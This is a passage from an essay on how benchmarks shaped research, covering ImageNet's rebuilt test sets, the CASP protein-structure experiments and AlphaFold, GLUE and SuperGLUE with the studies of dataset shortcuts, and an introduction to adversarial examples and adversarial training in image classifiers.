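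PASCAL VOC is the best evidence for ImageNet's influence. Its entrants worked on similar problems with the same computers, and many had more experience of detection than anyone in Toronto. Yet they stayed with hand-designed features until a network trained on ImageNet became available. The contest's rules would have allowed them to use one earlier, in a separate category for systems trained on outside data, but nobody entered that category for detection in 2012.

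The ImageNet dataset mattered more than the contest. It made it possible to train a large network on varied photographs, and researchers kept training on it for other tasks long afterwards. In 2022 Li and Krishna wrote that almost every method in computer vision started from a model trained on ImageNet. The contest ran for two years without changing anyone's methods, but it made the 2012 result hard to dismiss, because the Toronto team had beaten specialists on their own problem by a wide margin, with the test answers hidden.

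Without ImageNet, someone would probably have collected a comparable dataset within a few years, because search engines and online labour had made it cheap to do so. ImageNet therefore seems to have brought the shift in vision forward by a few years at most, and it did not create the winning method. It still passes the checks for redirection. The dominant method changed, a group known for neural networks rather than vision led the change, and the new methods outlasted the contest, which ended in 2017. The problem changed much less, since researchers had already been working on object recognition for years.

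AlexNet also avoided the trap that Bourlard had described, winning the first time it was entered. This was possible because Hinton's group had kept working on neural networks while they were unfashionable, and the data and processors were available by 2012.

### The rebuilt test sets

After 2012 the ImageNet contest rewarded improvements to neural networks, much as PASCAL VOC had rewarded improvements to part models. By the time it ended, the best systems had reached a top-5 accuracy of 97.3%, above a human score of about 95%. For years, most researchers had compared their systems on the same 50,000 validation images, whose labels were public. This gave reason to suspect that some of the progress was only adaptation to those images.

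In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building a new version of the test set. They used Flickr, one of the original sources, and collected photographs uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each image, following nearly the same instructions as the original workers. The researchers then chose ten images for each of the 1,000 categories, removed mislabeled ones, and ran existing systems on the new set.

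Every system did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from a top-1 accuracy of 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point. But the ranking hardly changed. The top system dropped to third place, with a score almost equal to the new leader's, and AlexNet stayed in 64th. A straight line fitted the results well:

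new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

If researchers had merely been adapting to the old images, the later systems should have lost the most, since they came after more years of tuning. The slope would then be less than 1. At 1.11, a system that gained 10 points on the old test gained about 11 on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they offer a simple model of how this could preserve the ranking. Each system has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The accuracy is then

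Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Take σ = 1 and two systems with skills of 1.5 and 1. On a test with μ = 0 they score 85.6% and 76.0%. If μ rises to 0.5, they score 76.0% and 63.8%. Both drop by about 10 points, the stronger one drops less, and the order stays the same. They don't claim that this is the true explanation. They also can't rule out that tuning had inflated every system's score by a similar amount.

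The level of the scores turned out to depend heavily on how the researchers used the workers' votes. They built three versions of the test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels:

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The difference of about 14 points between the first and last versions is as large as the gap between the weakest and strongest post-AlexNet networks tested. The ranking therefore reliably showed which network was better at this kind of photograph. The 97.3% figure and the comparison with the human score were much less informative about how well computers can see.

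ImageNet's labels also differ from the task that people took them to represent. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five wrong labels. Yet when Recht and colleagues showed original ImageNet pictures to new workers along with each picture's category, on average only 71% of them picked the image. These results are compatible because the workers who built ImageNet had confirmed that a picture contained the thing someone had searched for, not chosen the best of 1,000 labels for it. A photograph of a desk may enter the dataset through a search for a computer mouse, and a program that answers "keyboard" is then wrong on the top-1 measure, even if the keyboard fills most of the frame. To score well on such pictures, a program has to guess which search produced them, which isn't necessary for identifying the objects they show.

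## Protein structure: the CASP prediction experiments

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a three-dimensional shape, and what the protein does depends on that shape. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, has a pocket that holds a molecule containing the iron atom to which oxygen attaches. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, from its gene, but finding its shape is much harder. A common method is to crystallise the protein and analyse how X-rays scatter off it, which can take years or fail. Researchers therefore spent half a century trying to compute the shape from the sequence.

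The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has tested methods for predicting protein structure every two years since 1994. After years of small gains, an AI company with no history in the field won in 2018 and won again in 2020 by a very large margin. This resembles AlexNet's victory, but the winner could not have adapted to a familiar test set, because the correct structures were unpublished when the entrants made their predictions.

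### Blind prediction

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did poorly on real problems. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, suggest that some of the successes were "postdiction", meaning that researchers had predicted structures they already knew. An honest researcher who knows the right answer can keep adjusting a method until it produces that answer, and believe that the method works. John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues set up CASP to rule this out.

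Laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. The organisers release only the proteins' sequences. In 2020, research teams had three weeks to return a predicted structure, and automatic servers had 72 hours. Independent assessors, who knew the entrants only by number, then compared the predictions with the laboratories' structures. Assessors cannot compete in the part of the experiment they judge. Entrants who don't describe their methods cannot speak at the conference, a rule much like the disclosure requirement in DARPA's common task framework.

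This design prevents contamination because a system cannot have trained on a structure that isn't in any public database. The organisers don't need to inspect anyone's training data or guard the same answer file for years. Each round also has new proteins, so tuning a system on old targets doesn't reveal the next answers. The remaining risk is that the laboratories leak a structure, so CASP's 2026 call for targets forbids them to release papers, preprints or conference materials about it before the predictions are submitted.

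An unpublished target can still be easy to predict. Related proteins tend to have the same fold, so if a relative's structure is known, entrants may use it as a template. The organisers therefore grade targets by how much help of this kind is available. The hardest targets have no detectable relative with a known structure.

Blind prediction also takes a lot of laboratory work, because every test item requires a newly determined structure. CASP collected about 1,300 targets in its first sixteen rounds, while a single ImageNet contest used at least 100,000 test images. For the 2022 round, according to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*, laboratories offered 103 structures and the organisers released 98, but five of these were not ready in time for scoring. With so few targets, small differences in score are weak evidence that one entrant's method is better than another's.

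### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main score since 1998 has been the global distance test total score, or GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one so that they match as well as possible. It then checks how far one particular carbon atom in each residue (each amino acid in the chain) is from its true position:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of residues that a model places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If a model places 60% of residues within 1 ångström, 75% within 2, 90% within 4 and 95% within 8, its score is (60 + 75 + 90 + 95)/4, or 80. A residue that is 1.5 ångströms out counts towards every percentage except P₁.

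The older measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares the distances before averaging them, so a few large errors can give a mostly accurate model a poor score. Suppose a model of a 100-residue protein places 90 residues perfectly but has a loose end of ten residues, each 30 ångströms out of place. With the 90 correct residues aligned, the deviation is √(10 × 30² / 100), or about 9.5 ångströms, which is a poor score, but the model's GDT_TS is 90 out of 100.

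In Lupas and colleagues' rough guide to the scores, a model at 20 is largely random, one at 50 has the right overall fold, and above 80 the details are increasingly right. They put the accuracy of experimental structures at about 95. In their overview of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021), the organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues treat anything above about 90 as competitive with experiment. A score of 100 is very unlikely because the experimental structures also contain errors.

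### The slow years and co-evolution

In the first CASP round, predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random. Only the structure of a related protein helped reliably, and even then it was difficult to produce a model closer to the truth than that template. Physics-based methods, which searched for the shape with the lowest energy, seemed to make the errors worse. The New York Times used the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0" for its report on the second round.

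Scores improved over the next three rounds, mostly because better search tools found more distant relatives to use as templates. Physics-based methods had some impressive successes on small proteins but did not scale to larger ones. Lupas and colleagues write that overall progress largely stopped from 2002 until 2016. The overview of the 2006 round (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007, in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*) lists as highlights that predictions improved on the best single template and that automatic servers were catching up with human teams. These gains did not solve the hard targets.

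An old idea about evolution eventually helped. If two residues touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller. Across many related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program that finds such pairs can infer which parts of the chain are in contact, and enough contacts reveal the fold.

Researchers had tried to infer which positions in a protein touch from which ones change together since the first CASP experiments. The results were poor because positions can change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may be correlated even when they are far apart. Programs that examined one pair at a time couldn't separate these indirect correlations from direct ones. From about 2010, researchers used methods that fitted all the pairs at once, which let them discount a correlation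 between A and C that B already explained.

Deep neural networks further improved the contact predictions. They were first used for this at CASP in 2012, according to Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*. By 2014, contact prediction had become the main route to progress. In 2017, researchers showed that deep networks could also estimate the distances between residues, even for proteins with few known relatives. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who judged the hard targets in 2018, describe the 2016 and 2018 rounds as "2 consecutive huge transformations" in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*.

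### AlphaFold

DeepMind, the company behind AlphaZero, first entered CASP in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, estimated the probabilities of many possible distances between each pair of residues. It then converted these probabilities into penalties and adjusted the chain to minimize the total. In a simplified version, the penalty for a distance with probability p is −ln p. If two residues have a predicted 70% chance of being 6 to 8 ångströms apart and a 5% chance of being 14 to 16 apart, placing them 7 ångströms apart adds a penalty of 0.36, while placing them 15 apart adds 3.0.

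The GDT_TS of the best models for hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60 in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaFold had an unusually large lead, but it produced the best model in only about a third of cases. Other leading groups used much the same approach. Hou and colleagues' system, from the University of Missouri, also predicted distances with a deep network and ranked third out of 98. The jump therefore came from a change in methods that was already under way across the field, and it would probably have been sizeable even without DeepMind.

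This is much harder to say about 2020. AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4, and another group did better on only four targets. The trend line for the best models, nearly all of them from AlphaFold 2, was still at about 85 on the most difficult targets, where AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 while the next best model was below 60.

DeepMind's 2018 network learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure turned these into a shape. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 as a single system from sequence to structure, so that every part could be adjusted to reduce errors in the final shape. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had proposed this kind of training after the 2018 contest. AlphaFold 2 also used attention, a technique from language processing, to give some related sequences more weight than others. It made a first map of distances from these sequences, used the map to revise the weights,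 and repeated the process.

Group 427's results were so good that the assessors wondered whether it had cheated. At a meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the anonymous group was either close to solving the problem or had "cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory could test this with a protein from a microbe's membrane. It had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for almost a decade to turn the data into a structure, which requires a good approximate model to start from. Since nobody knew the structure, nobody could have leaked it. The laboratory solved it readily with group 427's models, while the other entrants' models were too inaccurate in their details to help. Twelve of the 20 highest-ranking groups on this target had submitted the output of the same public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, as their best answer.

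### What CASP added to the database

Gains at CASP had been small for a long time, but the contest had not made it hard to enter a new method. GDT_TS depends only on where a prediction places the atoms, and the leading scores on hard targets left plenty of room for improvement. But a neutral score can't explain the timing, because speech recognition's word error rate was just as neutral between methods and hidden Markov models still remained dominant for two decades.

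The timing depended mainly on data and methods from outside CASP. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, had grown for decades at a cost of billions of dollars. AlphaFold's 2018 network was trained on roughly 29,000 proteins, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*. Sequence databases supplied the related proteins that co-evolution methods need, and convolutional networks and attention came from other parts of machine learning. DeepMind could have trained AlphaFold 2 without CASP and tested it privately on held-back structures.

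CASP made the result credible to outsiders. The field had seen impressive claims collapse in the early 1990s, and even under blind conditions an assessor first thought the winner might have cheated. A company that announced scores from its own private test would have faced years of argument. Instead, Moult declared the problem solved for single protein chains at that round's conference. Most of CASP's targets were also harder to predict than the average newly solved structure, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

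The experiments also spread methods between groups. AlphaFold built on co-evolution techniques that academics had developed and tested at CASP. By 2020, other groups had surpassed AlphaFold's 2018 performance, in some cases with public servers. The two-year interval between experiments may also have helped by giving teams more time to rebuild a system than an annual contest would, though there is no direct evidence of this.

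CASP did not always point researchers in the right direction. In 2008 the organisers added a refinement category, in which entrants try to improve an approximate model. The organisers assumed that reaching atomic accuracy would require physics-based methods. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached that accuracy directly, and only four refinement methods improved their starting models on average. In their overview of that round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues conceded that the assumption seemed to be wrong.

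CASP meets the criteria for redirecting its field, but it deserves only limited credit. It probably did more to speed up the acceptance of AlphaFold 2 than to bring about its invention.

### New tasks after 2020

The field soon reorganised around AlphaFold. In 2022, methods based on it greatly improved predictions of complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024, the large majority of the 200 methods entered by 110 groups incorporated some version of AlphaFold. In most categories the best group did slightly better than AlphaFold alone. On complexes, the leaders gained an advantage by tuning, as groups had after AlexNet. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* attributes this advantage to better inputs, modelling only part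 of a sequence, and generating and sorting through very large numbers of candidate structures.

After the 2018 contest, some academics feared that industrial laboratories would do all the best work from then on. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* quotes AlQuraishi's report of their "existential angst". In 2021 he co-founded OpenFold, which rebuilds AlphaFold's methods as open-source software with money from drug companies. OpenFold gives academics access to the method that now dominates the field, but it doesn't by itself make the field's methods more varied.

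CASP's organisers responded by changing the tasks. For the 2022 round, according to *New prediction categories in CASP15*, they dropped refinement, contact prediction and one of the tests of accuracy estimates. They added categories for RNA, proteins bound to small molecules such as drugs, accuracy estimates for predicted complexes, and ensembles (the several shapes one molecule can take). Complexes had been a separate category since 2014, but now received much more attention.

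The results in 2024 were uneven:

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Almost no change since 2022, probably because scores had reached the limit of experimental accuracy |
| Protein complexes | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy |
| RNA | Deep learning no better than traditional methods, and both very poor without a template |
| Ensembles | Partial success on five of ten targets with several distinct shapes |
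| Proteins with small molecules | AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran as a control, beat every entrant |

A shortage of data is a likely reason for the failure on RNA, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures containing RNA alone in 2024. Leading groups on the new tasks also used older methods. The best RNA group combined a physics-based method with AlphaFold 3, and the most successful group on antibodies bound to their targets used a traditional method for fitting molecules together alongside several versions of AlphaFold. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the antibody result encouraging, but they had only eight of these complexes to test, and scores were poor on three. They also can't tell how much the traditional method contributed.

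CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) states that its main goal is to bring about breakthroughs where deep learning has not yet delivered, and makes immune complexes, such as antibodies bound to their targets, a separate category. In the call for targets, the organisers tell laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably too easy, and that they want the ones it struggles with. Choosing targets this way keeps the benchmark from saturating and gives rival methods a chance to outperform AlphaFold. It also makes the comparison less fair to AlphaFold, and a low score in 2026 can't be compared directly with an earlier one because the tests aren't equally hard.

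The first reported winner still used the existing systems. Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects the best structure they produce. The report relies on the team's account and gives rankings without scores, so the size of any improvement on immune complexes is unclear.

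## Language understanding: GLUE and SuperGLUE

In 2018, most programs that processed whole sentences did a single job, such as judging whether a film review was favourable or whether two questions meant the same thing. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a benchmark for systems that could do many such jobs. They said they wanted to spur the development of these general systems, so GLUE is a fair test of whether researchers can deliberately use a benchmark to change a field's methods.

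### Nine tasks and one average

GLUE combines nine existing English datasets. In two, a system judges a single sentence, for example whether it is grammatical. In three, it compares the meanings of two sentences, and in four, it decides whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets range from 634 examples to about 393,000. Wang and colleagues deliberately included small ones to favor systems that carry over knowledge from elsewhere, since a system trained from scratch learns little from so few examples. They put no limits on a system's design, whereas SentEval, an older collection, accepted only systems that converted each sentence separately into a list of numbers.

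Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the example that paid online workers saw when they wrote SNLI, a large inference dataset from Stanford. The example's premise is "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label |
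|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment (definitely true, given the premise) |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral (might be true) |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction (definitely not true) |

A system receives the premise and one hypothesis and predicts the label. Workers wrote the hypotheses for MultiNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, in the same way.

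A system's GLUE score is the plain average of its scores on nine tasks. Where a task has two metrics, the GLUE website averages those first. BERT, a system from Google, scored 60.5 and 94.9 on the single-sentence tasks, 87.4, 80.7 and 87.1 on the comparison tasks, and 86.3, 92.7, 70.1 and 65.1 on the inference tasks. These add up to about 725, which gives a GLUE score of 80.5. A specialised system that gained 20 points on one task would raise its GLUE score by only 2.2. GLUE's builders wanted to favour all-round systems, but *The Benchmark Lottery* criticises this kind of averaging for doing so, because some users may not need such systems.

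### Pre-training and fine-tuning

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their system in two steps. For the first, pre-training, they used about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of these, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. In "the judge paid the ___ in cash", for instance, it has to give words such as "builder" a high probability and "although" a low one. The text supplies the answers, so nobody needs to label it. The network also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text.

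In the second step, fine-tuning, the researchers added a small output layer to the pre-trained network and adjusted all of the network's parameters (340 million in the larger version) on a task's labeled examples. This took at most an hour on Google's cloud hardware. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, so BERT was a single system only in the sense that every copy had the same design and starting point.

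GLUE scores rose quickly:

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Best baseline at launch | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT, from OpenAI | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| 24 May 2019 | BigBird, a variant of BERT | 83.9 |
| Early July 2019 | Best system on the leaderboard | 88.4 |

The human score is 87.1, so a system passed it between late May and early July 2019, about fifteen months after launch. Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated this score in *Human vs. Muppet* by giving online workers 20 practice examples for each task and taking the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items. They called the estimate conservative, and their results support that. BERT easily beat the workers at spotting duplicate questions, but it had trained on 364,000 labeled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman themselves found it hard to work out what rule the labels followed. On items where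 all five workers agreed, the human score was 93.7 and BERT's was 83.5. When BERT was trained on only 500 examples per task, it scored 68.5, below the launch baseline.

One task, based on Winograd schemas, also had an outsized effect on the average. It requires a system to work out what a pronoun refers to. As late as May 2019, no system on the leaderboard scored higher than the 65.1% it would get by always giving the most common answer. Then several groups found a way to generate extra training data and reached 90.4%. A gain of that size adds 2.8 points to a nine-task average, more than twice the 1.3 points by which the top system beat the human estimate.

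### Whether GLUE changed the methods

The field moved from designing a system for each task to fine-tuning pre-trained ones. In *SuperGLUE*, GLUE's builders (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) argue that the earlier benchmark's mix of tasks and training-set sizes made it particularly good for showing what pre-trained models could do, and they point out that the developers of GPT and BERT both used it to showcase their models. Raji and colleagues describe how GLUE became a general marker of progress in language processing.

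GPT's results give this argument some support. Devlin and colleagues compared GPT with the best earlier result on each of eight GLUE tasks, leaving out the Winograd task. GPT scored higher on four tasks and lower on the other four, so task by task, one general design tied with a collection of specialists. But GPT averaged 75.1 and the specialists 74.0, so the general design won on average score, the measure GLUE used. BERT was ahead on both counts, beating the earlier results on all eight tasks and averaging 82.1.

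There is stronger evidence that pre-trained models would have arrived without GLUE. Researchers had been pre-training representations of single words for years, and from 2015 they were also pre-training networks for whole sentences and documents and then fine-tuning them. Vision researchers were already fine-tuning networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The best baseline at GLUE's launch used ELMo, a pre-trained model that was already available. BERT appeared six months after GLUE and also set records on SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark with its own leaderboard, so BERT's advantage would have been obvious without GLUE.

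GLUE therefore probably sped up the adoption of pre-trained models by months at most. After BERT, the pattern looks much more like absorption. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains on GLUE to ever larger models, more computing power, more data and better network designs.

### Answering without the premise

Before GLUE appeared, there was already evidence that a system could do well on inference tasks without making inferences. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and pairs of adjacent words. Nobody can know whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise they haven't seen, so such a classifier should get only about a third of the answers right on a fair test.

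| Dataset | Always the commonest label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, unfamiliar kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier was picking up the workers' habits. To write a contradiction quickly, workers often used words such as "nobody" or "never". For an entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one, and for a neutral hypothesis they added a reason or purpose. They may have learned some of these habits from the example in the instructions, which turns dogs into "animals", moves them "outdoors" and has the puppies running "to catch a stick". Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer, so length was another clue to the label.

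In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most common label. Its advantage was largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where workers had written the hypotheses.

Full systems may still have used the premise. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. One of the best systems of the time scored 87.6% on the easy MultiNLI items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The drop is large, but 64.1% is still far above chance, so the system was using some information from the premise. Some of the hard items may also be hard for reasons unrelated to these clues.

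Wang and colleagues knew of this work when they built GLUE. They kept MultiNLI but also wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference items, which did not count towards the GLUE score, and checked that hypothesis-only classifiers performed near chance on it. They scored it with a correlation measure where 0 means uninformed guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.80, while the best system in mid-2019 scored 0.42, even though the leaderboard average had already passed the human estimate.

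### The HANS test

A system that reads both sentences can still take shortcuts. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a system can get this right simply by noticing that the premise contains every important word of the hypothesis. The same shortcut gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS around three shortcuts of this kind:

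| A system assumes that a premise entails | Premise | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each of the three shortcuts, they wrote five sentence templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it fails, then generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000. Each item has two possible answers, and a system that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, so they reported separate scores for the items where the shortcut works and those where it fails.

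Four systems trained on MultiNLI, including the smaller version of BERT, were nearly perfect on HANS items where the shortcuts work. Where the shortcuts fail, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT had about 84% accuracy on MultiNLI but got 0% on items that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Online workers averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well whether or not the shortcuts worked, so they weren't relying on them.

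McCoy and colleagues put most of the blame on the training data. MultiNLI has 2,158 training examples that fit the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, and about half of those 261 contain a negation, which is another easy clue. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples, equal to about 8% of the original training set, BERT did very well on HANS, though the improvement didn't always extend to sentence types they had left out of the added data. HANS was useful for diagnosing a fault, but it gave researchers little reason to abandon BERT, because the same network could handle most of the test when trained on better examples.

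### Harder tests and moving tests

One response was to make a harder test of the same kind, as many fields do when a benchmark saturates. For SuperGLUE, from May 2019, the builders kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six from about 30 proposals, after removing those that were too easy for BERT. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related datasets, compared with an estimated 89.8 for humans. Wang and colleagues expected significant progress to require substantive innovations, for example in learning from few examples.

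Microsoft's DeBERTa, a larger model related to BERT, passed the estimated human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, about twenty months after the benchmark appeared. Models took slightly longer to reach that point than they had on GLUE, but SuperGLUE was also absorbed into the existing method of pre-training followed by fine-tuning.

The human estimate was again imprecise. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), SuperGLUE's builders used 100 items per task when they measured human performance themselves. On one of these tasks, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0. With 100 items, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way, so a small lead over that score is weak evidence that a system is better than people. The ranking of systems also depended on the choice of tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* re-ranked 55 models on each of the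 70 possible sets of four of the eight tasks, and found that six different models came first in at least one set.

The other response was to let people keep rewriting the test. *Dynabench* (2021) presents a website where people try to write new items that a current model gets wrong. For an inference task, someone might see a premise and the label "contradiction", and try to write a hypothesis that contradicts the premise but that the model labels as something else. Researchers can train a new model on the items the old one got wrong, and people then write items against the new model in the next round. Such a test is much harder to saturate because people write new items for each new model.

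Collecting data over several rounds also costs more. *HypoNLI* (2020) makes this objection and proposes correcting for the clues during training instead. As at CASP, scores from different rounds are hard to compare, because people look for items that the current model gets wrong.

Dynabench's developers later had the platform run submitted models itself, which let it report their speed, memory use and robustness as well as their accuracy (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, *Dynaboard*, 2021). *Dynatask* (2022) describes a way for other researchers to set up their own tasks.

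There is little sign that either response changed most researchers' methods. Both kept pre-trained networks and supplied new items for testing or training them. Some researchers did choose different problems, and a small line of work grew up around shortcuts. For example, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) trains a second classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone, and adjusts the main system's representation of the hypothesis to make that guess harder. Research on shortcuts has outlasted the leaderboards, which makes it the clearest case of redirection here, though it came from the studies that exposed the clues rather than from GLUE's score.

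As of 2026, neither GLUE nor SuperGLUE can separate the leading models, but the flaw in the data remains. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that inference items written by language models also contain giveaway clues, so replacing the human workers does not remove the problem. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses SNLI to test a training method that gives less weight to examples a hypothesis-only model finds easy. Neither this correction nor the addition of HANS-like examples made much difference to the standard scores. Leaving out the correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 points, and adding HANS-like examples raised BERT's score on MultiNLI only from 84.1% to 84.4%, even though it greatly changed the results on HANS.

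## Adversarial robustness: a safety property measured by one score

HANS exposed language systems that failed when two nouns swapped places. Image classifiers can fail on far smaller changes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that people could hardly see a difference. AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet contest the year before, mislabeled the altered photographs, and in one set of examples it labeled every one an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples, and they produced one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

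Random noise reduces accuracy much less than deliberately chosen changes do. A network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when they had so much noise that people could hardly read them. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of the deliberately altered images, so keeping a network's details secret might not protect it.

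Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples mainly because they behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose a classifier adds up 3,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.03 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.9, which may be enough to change the answer. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically changes by only about 0.016.

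Much of the early research had no security motive, but the finding soon looked like a safety problem. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives the usual example, in which a self-driving car reads a stop sign that someone has altered as a 45 mph speed limit.

### Robust accuracy

Researchers turned this worry into a score, most often using CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values, each ranging from 0 to 255. The standard rule lets an attacker change each value by at most 8, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the values to between 0 and 1.

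A rule of this kind is called a threat model. It specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a defence needs one even when security isn't its purpose, because otherwise no experiment could properly test whether the defence works.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, since each of an image's 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings. Testers instead run a program that searches for a change that causes an error, and they count the image as correct if the search fails. If one search finds errors on 3,000 of 10,000 images, the system scores 70%, but if a better search finds errors on 5,000, the same system scores 50%. Its true robust accuracy may be lower still. A careless test therefore makes a system look more robust than it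 is, which is not a problem with ImageNet's top-5 error.

On RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for this problem, an ordinary network that correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images has a robust accuracy of 0%. Unlike some later safety scores, robust accuracy therefore did not simply rise with general capability.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images as well as, or instead of, the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version in 2014. Aleksander Madry and colleagues used a more thorough search for harmful changes in 2017, and their version became the standard. Its objective is:

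min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, and f the network with parameters θ. S is the set of changes δ that alter no colour value by more than 8/255. L is the loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label, and E is the average over images. The inner part finds the allowed change that increases the loss most for each image, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to minimise the average of these worst losses.

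Suppose one setting of the parameters gives a loss of 0.1 on an unaltered image and 3.0 on its worst altered version, while another gives 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training selects the first setting, while adversarial training selects the second, even though that setting's loss on the unaltered image is higher. Madry's network also did worse on unaltered images, classifying 87.14% of the test images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the network with no defence.

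Adversarial training also takes more computing power than ordinary training, because it runs the search again and again. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with the usual ten-step search, each round of training takes nine times as much computing power as an ordinary one.

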